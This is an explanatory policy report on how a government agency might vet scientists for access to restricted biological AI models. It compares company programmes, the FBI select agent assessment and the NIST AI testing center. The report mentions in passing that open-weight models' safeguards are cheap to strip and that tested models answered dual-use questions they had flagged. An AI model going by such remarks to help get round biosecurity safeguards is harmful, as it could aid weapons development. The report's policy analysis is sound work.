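# Government agencies as hosts for vetting researchers' access to biological AI

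## What would a government vetting service for biological AI do?

Biological AI is artificial intelligence that substantially helps with biological research. It includes general models with strong biology skills, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and biological design tools, which scientists train on data such as DNA or protein sequences to predict how a molecule behaves or to design a new one. Much of this help is dual-use, meaning that someone could use it to develop either a vaccine or a weapon. The companies and laboratories that run the models (the providers) have therefore turned to managed access, which limits the riskier functions to people who have passed a check.

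Each provider currently checks researchers by its own rules. Under a government vetting service, a public agency would check researchers for all the providers, and the providers would act on its decisions. An organization that does this is called a vetting host. A university network or a non-profit could also be a host, so the case for an agency depends on what it could do that they cannot, and on what it would do worse.

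### Why providers restrict biology

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

When Anthropic, which makes Claude, released its general model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. Classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, monitor the model's traffic, and when one detects a biology request in the restricted range, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic narrowed that range in August. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing, but requests about virology, toxicology and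 molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

Better classifiers can only partly separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones, because someone with bad intentions could send the same request, word for word, as a legitimate researcher. For example, a laboratory that makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a blood-pressure drug, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Vetting the people who send requests, as well as the requests themselves, adds information that the text lacks.

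The size of the danger is disputed. Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help is its own assessment. In a September 2026 Financial Times report, which The Irish Times ran as *Artificial intelligence*, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk. The providers are acting on partial tests. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biology work at the think tank RAND, pointed out in the same report that nobody can run the full experiment, since it would mean building a bioweapon.

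### How the companies vet today

OpenAI runs several programmes. The one described in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models and is open to organisations, not individuals. The person who fills in the form must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to act for the organisation, and must give a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Accepted purposes range from vaccine development to supervised teaching and regulatory work.

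The terms leave much of the policing to the customer. The customer must attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue insiders (with background checks "where appropriate") and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must also tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If a customer's breach of the terms leads to a third party's claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, although some government bodies are exempt.

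Access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for the life sciences, is more restricted. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks for research with clear public benefit, sound governance with a named person accountable for safety, and security that limits the model to staff with an approved need. The applicant also goes through a government ID check. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the remaining steps. A verified member of the organisation submits the research plan and intended use, and OpenAI decides which tier the organisation qualifies for. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and the Research tier is for frontier biology. An owner or administrator then accepts the terms and prices before anyone can switch the model on. Laboratories at US universities can apply through their principal investigator.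 Refused applicants can follow the instructions in the decision notice and, if those are unclear, contact customer support.

OpenAI gives teams free access to the model for defensive work through Rosalind Biodefense, which it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It sponsors teams that build tools for early detection, epidemic modelling or DNA order screening, and accepts qualified applicants from any country. It has also extended access to selected US government and allied partners. OpenAI says in *Rosalind Biodefense Program* that it has too many applications to give detailed feedback, but rejected teams may revise their ideas and apply again.

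Approved researchers still get a model with safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions with existing contracts access to models that answer dual-use questions in more detail but block anything associated with weaponisation.

Anthropic offers one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable is generally available, and Mythos goes only to users in trusted access programmes. For biologists there is a Life Sciences Verification Program, with Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models under looser biology safeguards. In August 2026, in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company wrote that it was setting up Mythos-class access for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants.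 It did not say which checks, if any, the government performs. (Under Executive Order 14409, developers and the government already choose "trusted partners" together for early access to powerful models.)

The Irish Times reports that Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced capabilities, but the report doesn't give the criteria. More detail is available on an older and milder case, AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Carter and Butchello (2026) write in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that anyone can use a version of it through an API, which lets people run a model without holding a copy. Users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the model itself.

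### Six functions, and one virologist

The same jobs recur across these programmes, some of them done thoroughly and some hardly at all. A vetting host would have to do six things, or find someone else to do them:

1. **Proving identity:** establishing that the applicant is who she claims to be.
2. **Confirming affiliation:** establishing that she works where she says, and that her employer does this kind of research.
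3. **Checking security records:** searching police, immigration and intelligence files for grounds to refuse her.
4. **Judging the scientific purpose:** deciding whether her project is legitimate and needs the restricted functions.
5. **Issuing and withdrawing approval:** telling providers what she may use, and telling them when that changes.
6. **Hearing appeals:** giving her a way to contest a refusal or a withdrawal.

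Ines Duarte, a fictional virologist, is a Portuguese citizen who runs an influenza laboratory at an American state university. She wants to use a restricted model to help predict which changes in the virus would let it escape a candidate vaccine.

A company can check a researcher's identity with a passport and perhaps a video call. Her university can confirm her affiliation, since it knows whether she still works there and which students belong on the account. An agency would have to ask the university for that information anyway.

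A company can do only part of the security check. It can compare Duarte's name with government sanctions lists and pay for a commercial background check. It cannot search intelligence files or run the kind of check the FBI does before a scientist may handle pathogens on the US select agent list. Much of the information about her may also be in Lisbon, where an American agency could at least ask for it.

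Judging her purpose requires scientific expertise, and a clean police record is almost no help. Predicting vaccine escape is ordinary vaccine science, but a weapon designer would want the same predictions. Someone who understands influenza has to read her plan, her grant papers and the university biosafety committee's opinion, and decide whether she needs this model for the work.

If she passes, the approval has to specify which models and functions it covers, which members of her laboratory can use them, and for how long. Withdrawing the approval later is harder than issuing it, because the evidence will mostly come from how her group uses the model, which the provider sees and the host does not. If, eight months later, the provider notices a student's account sending questions about toxins that have nothing to do with influenza, the host and every other provider that relied on the same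 approval need to know quickly.

A researcher might also be refused access because her name matches someone else's on a screening list. To correct the mistake, she needs to know the reason for the refusal, or enough of it to respond, and she needs to reach someone other than the person who refused her. Customer support is poorly suited to handling such appeals.

### Vetting without an agency

Two proposals from 2026 would spread managed access without a new government body. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, propose stricter checks where the danger is greater. They sort biological design tools into four risk levels and distinguish between downloading a model and using it through an API. Someone who downloads a full model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), can remove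 the safeguards and pass the model on. When someone uses an API, the developer can monitor the queries, so a lighter check is enough.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
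| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes, validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

An "identifiable, legitimate" user needs a working email address or phone number and a plausible institution. A user who must give a reason also shows government ID or takes a call, and points to publications or other signs of belonging to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer looks at grant documents or institutional oversight, or calls one of the user's colleagues who knows the plans. These checks cover identity, affiliation and purpose well, but none of them includes a search of police or security records.

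The framework was developed from interviews and a workshop, so nobody yet knows how well its checks would catch someone determined to lie. Carter and Butchello also accept that developers would need extra resources and continuing support to run the checks for levels 3 and 4. This need is a reason to have a shared host, though not necessarily a public one.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, base their plan on banking's "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify who their customers are. Under their plan, Duarte would apply through her university. The university would confirm her role, vouch for the project and check that she is not on a government exclusion list, such as the Treasury's sanctions list or the Commerce Department's Entity List. The provider would keep a list of institutions it trusts, with stricter entry requirements for stronger models.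 Independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them.

After vetting, the provider would still screen outputs for resemblance to known pathogens and look for use that departs from the declared purpose. If an influenza vaccine researcher generated something that looked like a viral protein, a reviewer would check the declared purpose and allow it. The reviewer would investigate further if the user had signed up to study mitochondrial genomes. Providers would share a list of people and institutions whose access they had revoked, and a university that kept vouching for the wrong people could lose access for all its staff. Feldman and colleagues say that this needs no new law, because companies could already write all of it into their terms of service.

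The plan is attractive because it is cheap and fast, and it leaves the affiliation check to employers, who know who works for them. But it relies heavily on those employers. A university wants its professors to have the best tools, and it has no more access to intelligence files than OpenAI does. The shared list would also create a private licensing system if one company's decision could shut a person out of every major model, and a mistaken entry would follow Duarte from one provider to the next. Feldman and colleagues want a human to review each case before a provider suspends anyone, but that reviewer would presumably work for the provider.

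### What an agency would add

The clearest advantage of a government service is that it could check police and intelligence records that aren't public. Neither of these proposals gives the people doing the checks access to such records, and governments are unlikely to share them with a software company. It is less certain how much these checks would help, since a first-time offender has no record.

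An agency could also have powers that a company cannot get from a contract. OpenAI can end Duarte's access and sue her university. With the right legislation, a government could demand documents, fine or prosecute an applicant who lied, and order every provider to honour a withdrawal. It would also have no sales to protect, whereas Feldman and colleagues worry that a company may hesitate to revoke access for fear of losing business to a rival.

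A government agency would also be more accountable than a company that acts at its sole discretion, which owes a refused applicant very little. Legislators can question an agency's director, auditors can count its refusals, and courts can sometimes overturn them, though judges tend to defer when the government cites national security.

The biggest gain for working scientists might be needing one vetting decision instead of several. At OpenAI alone, approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research, approval for a ChatGPT workspace does not carry over to the API, and one laboratory's approval does not cover a neighboring department. Duarte would then have to apply separately to Anthropic.

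### What it could make worse

A single decision would also make it easier to shut a researcher out. A scientist whom OpenAI turns down today can try Anthropic, but a refusal from a single host would deny her access everywhere. Because the agency's leaders answer to politicians, a government that disliked her research, her university or her country could block her with one instruction, which would now take the cooperation of several companies.

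Delay is a more ordinary worry. Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology classifier within weeks. Public agencies rarely change their rules that quickly, and if the agency doing the vetting falls behind during an outbreak, every applicant has to wait.

Some researchers would wait longer than others. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A national agency could worsen this bias, because it holds few records on scientists abroad and may find it safer to refuse someone it knows nothing about. Rosalind Biodefense does accept applications from everywhere, although it has said nothing about refusals.

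No host, public or private, can control access to a model once its developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall them. In an interview that RAND published in October 2026, Guerra said that her team had tested several of these open-weight models, found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models, and found it trivial and cheap to remove their safeguards. But Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities available nowhere else. Both statements could be true if Fable 5 is well ahead of the models RAND tested. The value of vetting depends a good deal on the size of that lead. A vetting service can keep the hosted models' extra capabilities from attackers for as long as the lead lasts, which may not be long, but it mostly inconveniences honest people if a free download does nearly the same job.

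Guerra does not conclude from this that managed access is pointless. RAND's strategy against a pandemic-scale attack has four layers: managing access to information, through both model safeguards and managed access; screening orders to keep materials such as synthetic DNA from bad actors; detecting misuse early; and responding to an attack, and tracing it, fast enough to deter the next one. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not, by themselves, slow a state with a weapons programme. A vetting service should likewise be judged by whether it might stop a lone attacker, not by whether it could slow such a state by itself.

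### Does managed access suit design tools?

A more basic objection would apply whoever ran the checks. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), argues that managed access is probably the wrong remedy for the design tools available at the time. Security experts have not specified which threats concern them, so developers cannot tell which tools need managed access or whom to exclude. Managed access also hinders scientists who want to improve a tool or build on it. Academic groups, which make many of these tools, cannot afford to run such a system.

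The objection is much weaker for general models. OpenAI and Anthropic have the money, already run their models behind an interface, and already restrict biological uses. A virologist using their models can choose between being vetted and using a weaker model.

The reply is less complete for design tools. The NTI framework would leave very-low-risk tools entirely open, so most of the burden would fall on a minority of developers, and some APIs let outside scientists adapt a model with their own data without holding a copy. A shared host would take over part of the expense that Rivera thinks academic groups cannot bear. The complaint about undefined threats is harder to answer. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, adapted from a rubric that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in the same month as Rivera's paper. But they concede that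 nobody has established best practice for assigning a tool to a risk level. Until somebody does, an agency that vetted users of academic design tools would not know which tools were dangerous enough to restrict.

Rivera does not expect the objection to hold forever. He thinks new tools could merit tighter control in the near to medium term, and he wants either an interagency task force or a new central agency to define the threats. He also recommends that the Department of Energy's national laboratories fund infrastructure to host high-risk models under tiered access. The laboratories would need someone to decide who gets access.

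## How does the US already clear people to handle dangerous pathogens?

The US government has vetted individual scientists for access to dangerous pathogens for more than twenty years. Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a federal list that includes the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. Anyone who wants to work with one needs approval from the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, run the program together, and the FBI searches records on each applicant. FSAP is the closest working example of what a vetting host for biological AI would do.

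Most influenza research falls outside the programme. The list includes avian influenza virus and the reconstructed 1918 pandemic virus, but not ordinary seasonal strains, so Duarte could run her laboratory for years without applying. She would have to apply, however, if she wanted to test her vaccine against the 1918 virus.

### From application to approval

Her university has to register first. It names a responsible official, who handles its dealings with the programme, and submits a form that describes the building, the agents, the people who will have access and their work. Because the 1918 virus is on the HHS part of the list, the form goes to the CDC. Staff there review it, inspect the laboratory and issue a certificate once the university meets every requirement. The university must normally renew the certificate every three years.

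Registration can take years. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported approving seven new registrations in 2024. One of the applications dated from 2019, one from 2022 and four from 2023. Some of the delay may come from the laboratories, which have to correct any problems inspectors find.

Under the programme's main statute, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (42 U.S.C. 262a), the university must also decide who has a legitimate need to handle the agent, give access only to those people, and send their names to the government. A parallel law covers the Department of Agriculture's part of the list.

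The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes the paperwork. The responsible official adds Duarte to the registration and obtains a personal identification number for her. She writes the number on an FBI form, the official reviews and signs it, and the university sends it directly to the FBI with two fingerprint cards. On the form, which the FBI publishes with instructions, she gives her position, addresses and citizenships and attaches a photograph. She also answers nine questions with yes, no or unsure, but these all concern legal bars, such as convictions and immigration status, and she never has to explain what she wants to do with the virus.

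An FBI unit in Clarksburg, West Virginia, then carries out the security risk assessment, described in the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). Analysts compare her fingerprints with criminal, military, immigration and Canadian police records. They look up her name in court files, the no-fly list, mental health records from the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, and a file of people the government has refused firearms. They also search classified FBI databases, which cover open investigations.

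If the analysts find any of the following, she is a "restricted person" and the programme must refuse her:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, whatever the actual sentence
- flight from justice
- unlawful drug use, which includes marijuana use within the past year, even in states where it is legal
- unlawful presence in the United States
- commitment to a mental institution, or a formal finding that a mental condition makes her dangerous or unable to manage her affairs
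- nationality of a state that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism (unless she is a permanent resident), or work on behalf of such a state
- a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- membership of, or work for, a terrorist organisation

The programme has more discretion when an applicant is only under suspicion. It may refuse or limit access if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the applicant of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of being a foreign agent. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says it may also refuse access when necessary to protect public health, animals or plants.

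The FBI reports its result to the CDC, which grants or denies access. Approval lasts up to three years. During that time, the FBI receives an automatic alert if police arrest her or, because she was born abroad, if her details turn up again in the Department of Homeland Security's biometric database. If she still needs access after three years, she files a new form, normally without new fingerprints.

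Other registered laboratories can reuse her approval. A second laboratory can add her under the same identification number without another assessment.

The responsible official can ask for a faster assessment for good cause, such as an outbreak or a short visit by a prominent researcher. In a public health emergency, the HHS secretary can exempt someone from the rules for 30 days and extend the exemption once. A vetting service for AI would need similar ways to speed up or waive its checks.

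### Refusals, appeals and delays

The programme turns away very few people. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved individuals. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons. From the start of the programme to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and identified 500 restricted persons, or about one in 177.

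A low refusal rate doesn't show whether the assessment works, because people with criminal records may not apply and a responsible official has little reason to put forward someone who will fail. None of the 18 people restricted in 2024 fell under the bars concerned with terrorism. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one fell under the mental health bar.

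Even the seven immigration cases may include people who did nothing wrong. According to the FBI's instructions for the form, if a foreign scientist applies before entering the US, the immigration check will find no record of legal entry and the FBI will classify the applicant as an unlawful alien. If Duarte had submitted the form from Lisbon a week before she moved, she would have become a restricted person. The programme's figures do not separate such cases from real immigration violations.

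Someone the programme refuses has 180 days to appeal in writing, and stays barred in the meantime. HHS reviews the decision and may rely on evidence it withholds from the applicant if disclosure could compromise national security or an investigation. The applicant can then go to court, where the judge may read the withheld evidence and can require the government to give the applicant an edited version or a summary to respond to.

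Four people appealed in 2024, and none succeeded. In December 2008, the CDC reported that 21 of the 51 appeals since the programme began had overturned the original decision. Four cases are too few to show whether the FBI has become more accurate since then, but the earlier reversals are a good reason for any new vetting service to have a working appeal process from its first day.

The annual report gives no processing time for assessments, and the available figures are old. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), the FBI unit had 3,855 applications pending in November 2003, 628 of them for more than 45 days. By June 2004 it had cut the total to 401, and after that it routinely finished assessments in 45 days or less. A service for vetting AI users could face a similar rush of applications at the start, when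 everyone who already relies on the models would apply at once.

### What the assessment does not test

The FBI may search the databases only to find out whether a person falls into one of the categories in the law. It does not assess whether Duarte is a competent virologist, whether her experiment is worth doing or whether she means harm. The closest it comes to checking her intentions is looking for suspected involvement in terrorism, which it can find only if an agency already has her in its files.

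The assessment does not test competence. The programme requires clearance for anyone who could get hold of an agent, and the roles that the responsible official can choose for an applicant include janitor, IT and animal care staff as well as principal investigator. An AI provider that treated select agent approval as proof of expertise would give a janitor the same access as the head of the laboratory.

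Programme staff do give the science a limited review in another part of the process. A laboratory must describe its work when it registers and get approval to change that description. In 2024 the programme approved 126 new work objectives and 551 changes to existing ones or their attachments. Staff review these to check whether the work is lawful and the laboratory suitable for it, which is a narrower question than whether the research is worth the risk.

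Three types of experiment also need individual permission:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, where that could make the disease harder to control
- making DNA with the genes for the most lethal toxins
- combining the SARS virus with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19

The programme received two such requests in 2024, both for versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them. With so few requests, its staff get little practice in judging individual projects. None of the three types covers vaccine escape, which Duarte wants the AI model to predict.

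People need an extra check to work with Tier 1 agents, the government's category for those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Of the 230 registered organisations, 119 have approval for at least one Tier 1 agent. Their staff need the FBI assessment and must also join a suitability programme run by the laboratory, which assesses their reliability before they get access and continues to do so afterwards. Colleagues may notice a grievance or a drinking problem that would not appear in an FBI database.

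This part of the system comes closest to judging a researcher's intentions, and it relies on people who see the researcher every day. An agency that vets researchers for access to biological AI would have to rely on employers too, but it could also use the AI provider's record of what the researcher asked the model.

### Could the programme vet AI users?

The select agent programme mostly could not cover access to biological AI under its present statute, which governs the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins. HHS must list every biological agent and toxin that could pose a severe threat to public health, after weighing its effects, how contagious it is and whether treatments exist. AI models, protein designs and written instructions for growing a virus are not agents or toxins, so HHS could not bring a model under the programme simply by adding it to the list.

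Officials can change much by regulation within those limits, but it takes time. A January proposal in the Federal Register (2024) covered record-keeping, restricted experiments and Tier 1 security, among other things. The final rule that APHIS (2024) issued in December only removed pathogens from the list, including three species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that laboratories had most often registered with the CDC. Once it took effect on 16 January 2025, a laboratory that worked only with those species no longer needed the programme's clearance for anyone. The law requires a review of the list at least every two years. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time, so a list of restricted models reviewed on the same schedule would usually be out of date.

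Here is a rough division of the six vetting functions, based on the statute and the programme's current procedures. The middle column assumes that officials can change regulations and privacy notices but that Congress passes no new legislation.

| Function | Possible tomorrow | Possible with a rule change | Needs a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | A provider accepts a cleared researcher's existing approval as evidence | The programme confirms the approval directly to the provider | Identifying people who do not work with select agents |
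| Confirming affiliation | A responsible official vouches for cleared staff | The programme confirms that someone is still on a laboratory's registration | Covering people without a registered laboratory |
| Checking security records | A provider relies on an FBI assessment that is still valid | The programme tells the provider when an approval ends | Running the FBI assessment for AI access alone |
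| Judging the scientific purpose | Staff review work with select agents, as now | Staff also review select agent experiments that researchers design with AI | Judging projects that involve no select agent |
| Issuing and withdrawing approval | For select agents only | For select agents only | Issuing decisions that AI providers must follow |
| Hearing appeals | For select agents only | For select agents only | Hearing appeals about access to a model |

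As it stands, the programme could help at most 8,902 people. They might still be a sensible group to start with, because they already have lawful access to dangerous pathogens and the FBI already monitors them for arrests. But a model's help could also be most dangerous in their hands, because they have the materials and many of them have the skills. An approval would save a provider some work on identity and security records, but the provider would still have to ask researchers how they planned to use the model.

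Direct confirmation by the programme would be more reliable than a letter from the university, but it would raise privacy and security problems. Applicants give the FBI their details so that it can decide on access to select agents, and the privacy notice on the form describes that purpose. The government would probably have to change the notice before it could share results with OpenAI or Anthropic. Each confirmation would also identify a registered laboratory to an AI company. The law keeps the names and locations of these laboratories out of public records requests because a thief could use a list of them to find the pathogens.

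The biggest gap is people who have no registered laboratory. An employee or student cannot apply to FSAP on her own; an organisation that holds or wants a select agent has to put her forward. Academic institutions make up 36% of the registered organisations, or about 83. Many people who use biological AI work only on computers, on harmless organisms, or for a start-up with no high-containment laboratory. Duarte's collaborators in Portugal could not apply either, because applicants have to be physically in the United States. To cover these people, Congress would have to let the FBI run its assessment for people who will not handle pathogens.

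Withdrawing access would be difficult even with a new law. FSAP conducted 196 inspections in 2024, and laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of an agent. They reported nine losses, most of them due to poor record-keeping. These methods suit physical samples, but a researcher can forward a model's answer to a hundred people without anything going missing from the laboratory. The programme would therefore need constant reports from the providers, and staff who could tell a suspicious series of questions from an ordinary one.

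The enforcement powers would be more useful to copy. Breaking the select agent rules can cost an individual up to $250,000 and an organisation up to $500,000, and lying on the FBI form is punishable by up to five years in prison. Inspectors may enter a registered laboratory, and the programme can suspend its registration, in whole or in part, though it suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024.

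### The government's own laboratories

The programme also has a built-in conflict of interest, because HHS and the Department of Agriculture each run some of the select agent laboratories they regulate. An inspector who finds a serious problem at one of these laboratories may create trouble for the head of her own department. Federal laboratories made up 13% of the registered organisations in 2024 and held 30% of the access approvals.

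The conflict affects some parts of the programme more than others. The FBI searches scientists' records, and it belongs to the Department of Justice, so neither of the departments that run the programme controls that step. The list of legal bars to access also leaves little room for favours. Inspections involve more judgment, as do discretionary refusals, where officials must decide how serious a suspicion is.

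Assessing the purpose of AI projects would require even more judgment. If HHS did it, its officials would rule on applications from HHS scientists, including some competing with university laboratories for the same results. As a partial remedy, APHIS could decide on applicants from HHS, and the CDC on applicants from the Department of Agriculture, although both agencies would still answer to the same president.

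## Could the federal AI testing center run the vetting?

The Commerce Department's AI testing center has almost the opposite strengths to the select agent programme. Its staff know a great deal about what AI models can do, but they don't decide who may use one. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of which companies adopt by choice.

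### What the center does

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in a department statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. By then an executive order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

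The center's work has changed less than its name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make the center permanent, said in January that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Its emphasis has moved from safety towards standards, security and competition with China.

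NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current mission. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, writes guidelines with the rest of NIST and is the industry's main contact in the government.

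Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading developer.

A chemistry test from October is an example of this work. Scale AI, which works with the center, wrote 600 questions with ambiguous uses, such as how to synthesise a protein, and tried them on about 30 leading models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. They usually answered even when they had flagged a question as dual-use, and Scale found no sign that they answered less when the risk was high and the benefit low. If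 models are also poor at deciding which biology questions to refuse, that is an argument for vetting users.

### Testing a model and vetting a person

The center could test whether a model predicts vaccine escape well enough to be dangerous, but the result would be the same whether the user was Duarte or an impostor. To tell them apart, someone has to check her passport, employer, records and research plan.

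The center has some of the knowledge a vetting service needs. Its tests could show which functions are dangerous enough to restrict, a question Rivera found unanswered for design tools. It already deals with the developers, so it would know whom to contact when an approval is withdrawn. The rest of NIST could also help. It writes federal guidelines on proving a person's identity online, and in July it launched a programme to test models in fields that include genomics (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

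The center is much less equipped to vet researchers. Its mission includes coordinating with the intelligence agencies on ways to evaluate models, but doesn't give it access to FBI files or a role in deciding whether a laboratory's project is legitimate. It would have to build an application system, a staff of reviewers and an appeals process from nothing, on a budget of about $10 million a year.

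The center already has difficulty hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that people with the right testing skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to bring talented people in for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short tours may suit model testing, where the technology changes every few months, but they suit vetting less. If Duarte appeals, or applies again in three years, she needs someone in the office who remembers why it refused her. An expert on leave from an AI company would also have a conflict of interest when deciding who could use that company's models, or a rival's.

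Running the vetting could also strain the center's friendly relations with developers and make its testing harder. Developers let the center test their models voluntarily. If it began refusing their customers or ordering them to cut off a university, some might become less willing to share their next model.

### A center without a law of its own

Congress has never formally authorized the center, according to FedScoop. It operates under NIST's general powers, which come partly from a section on AI that Congress added to NIST's governing law through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (US Code notes, reproduced by CustomsMobile). These powers cover research, voluntary agreements and guidelines, but they do not let NIST license researchers or require a company to deny a researcher access.

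A bill in the House would give the center its own legal basis and yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9363, its director would have to:

- make voluntary agreements to test advanced models for national security risks, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones
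- evaluate and improve defences against threats such as jailbreaks, tampering and data leaks
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and assess whether developers adopt them
- compare American AI with systems from foreign adversaries

The bill does not list vetting users among the center's tasks. The director might justify it under two broader provisions, a duty to "seek to reduce any risk of misuse" of AI systems and a catch-all for other actions needed to carry out the center's work. These could plausibly support advice to providers about vetting, but not a binding system. The bill expressly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, so OpenAI could ignore the center's decision if it refused Duarte.

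The bill's confidentiality rules would also fit vetting badly. Information that a developer gives the center would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the center could not publish it without the developer's consent. Such secrecy makes sense for details of an unreleased model. But if OpenAI reported that someone in Duarte's laboratory had asked suspicious questions, and the center handled the report as part of its duties, Duarte could not use a freedom of information request to find out what OpenAI had written. A vetting law would need a separate rule that let applicants see and answer the case against them.

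Congress seems to intend the center to be a small technical body. The bill gives it special authority to hire up to 15 highly paid technical experts. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By comparison, the select agent programme grants thousands of approvals a year.

Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. It had not reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte suggested that Congress might combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill does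 not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

The bill could well return, since both parties supported it in committee. A new version could add vetting, and even the current one would let the Commerce Secretary study what further authority the center should have.

### Executive Order 14409

The government already helps choose who gets early access to some powerful models, but NIST has only a small part in it. Much of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals with defending computer networks. Agencies must strengthen their own systems, set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws and give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. Section 3 covers access to new models.

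According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president gave the job to three departments: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days to design a process with these steps:

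1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's advanced cyber capabilities with a classified test, and the director of the NSA decides whether it meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners who will have early access.

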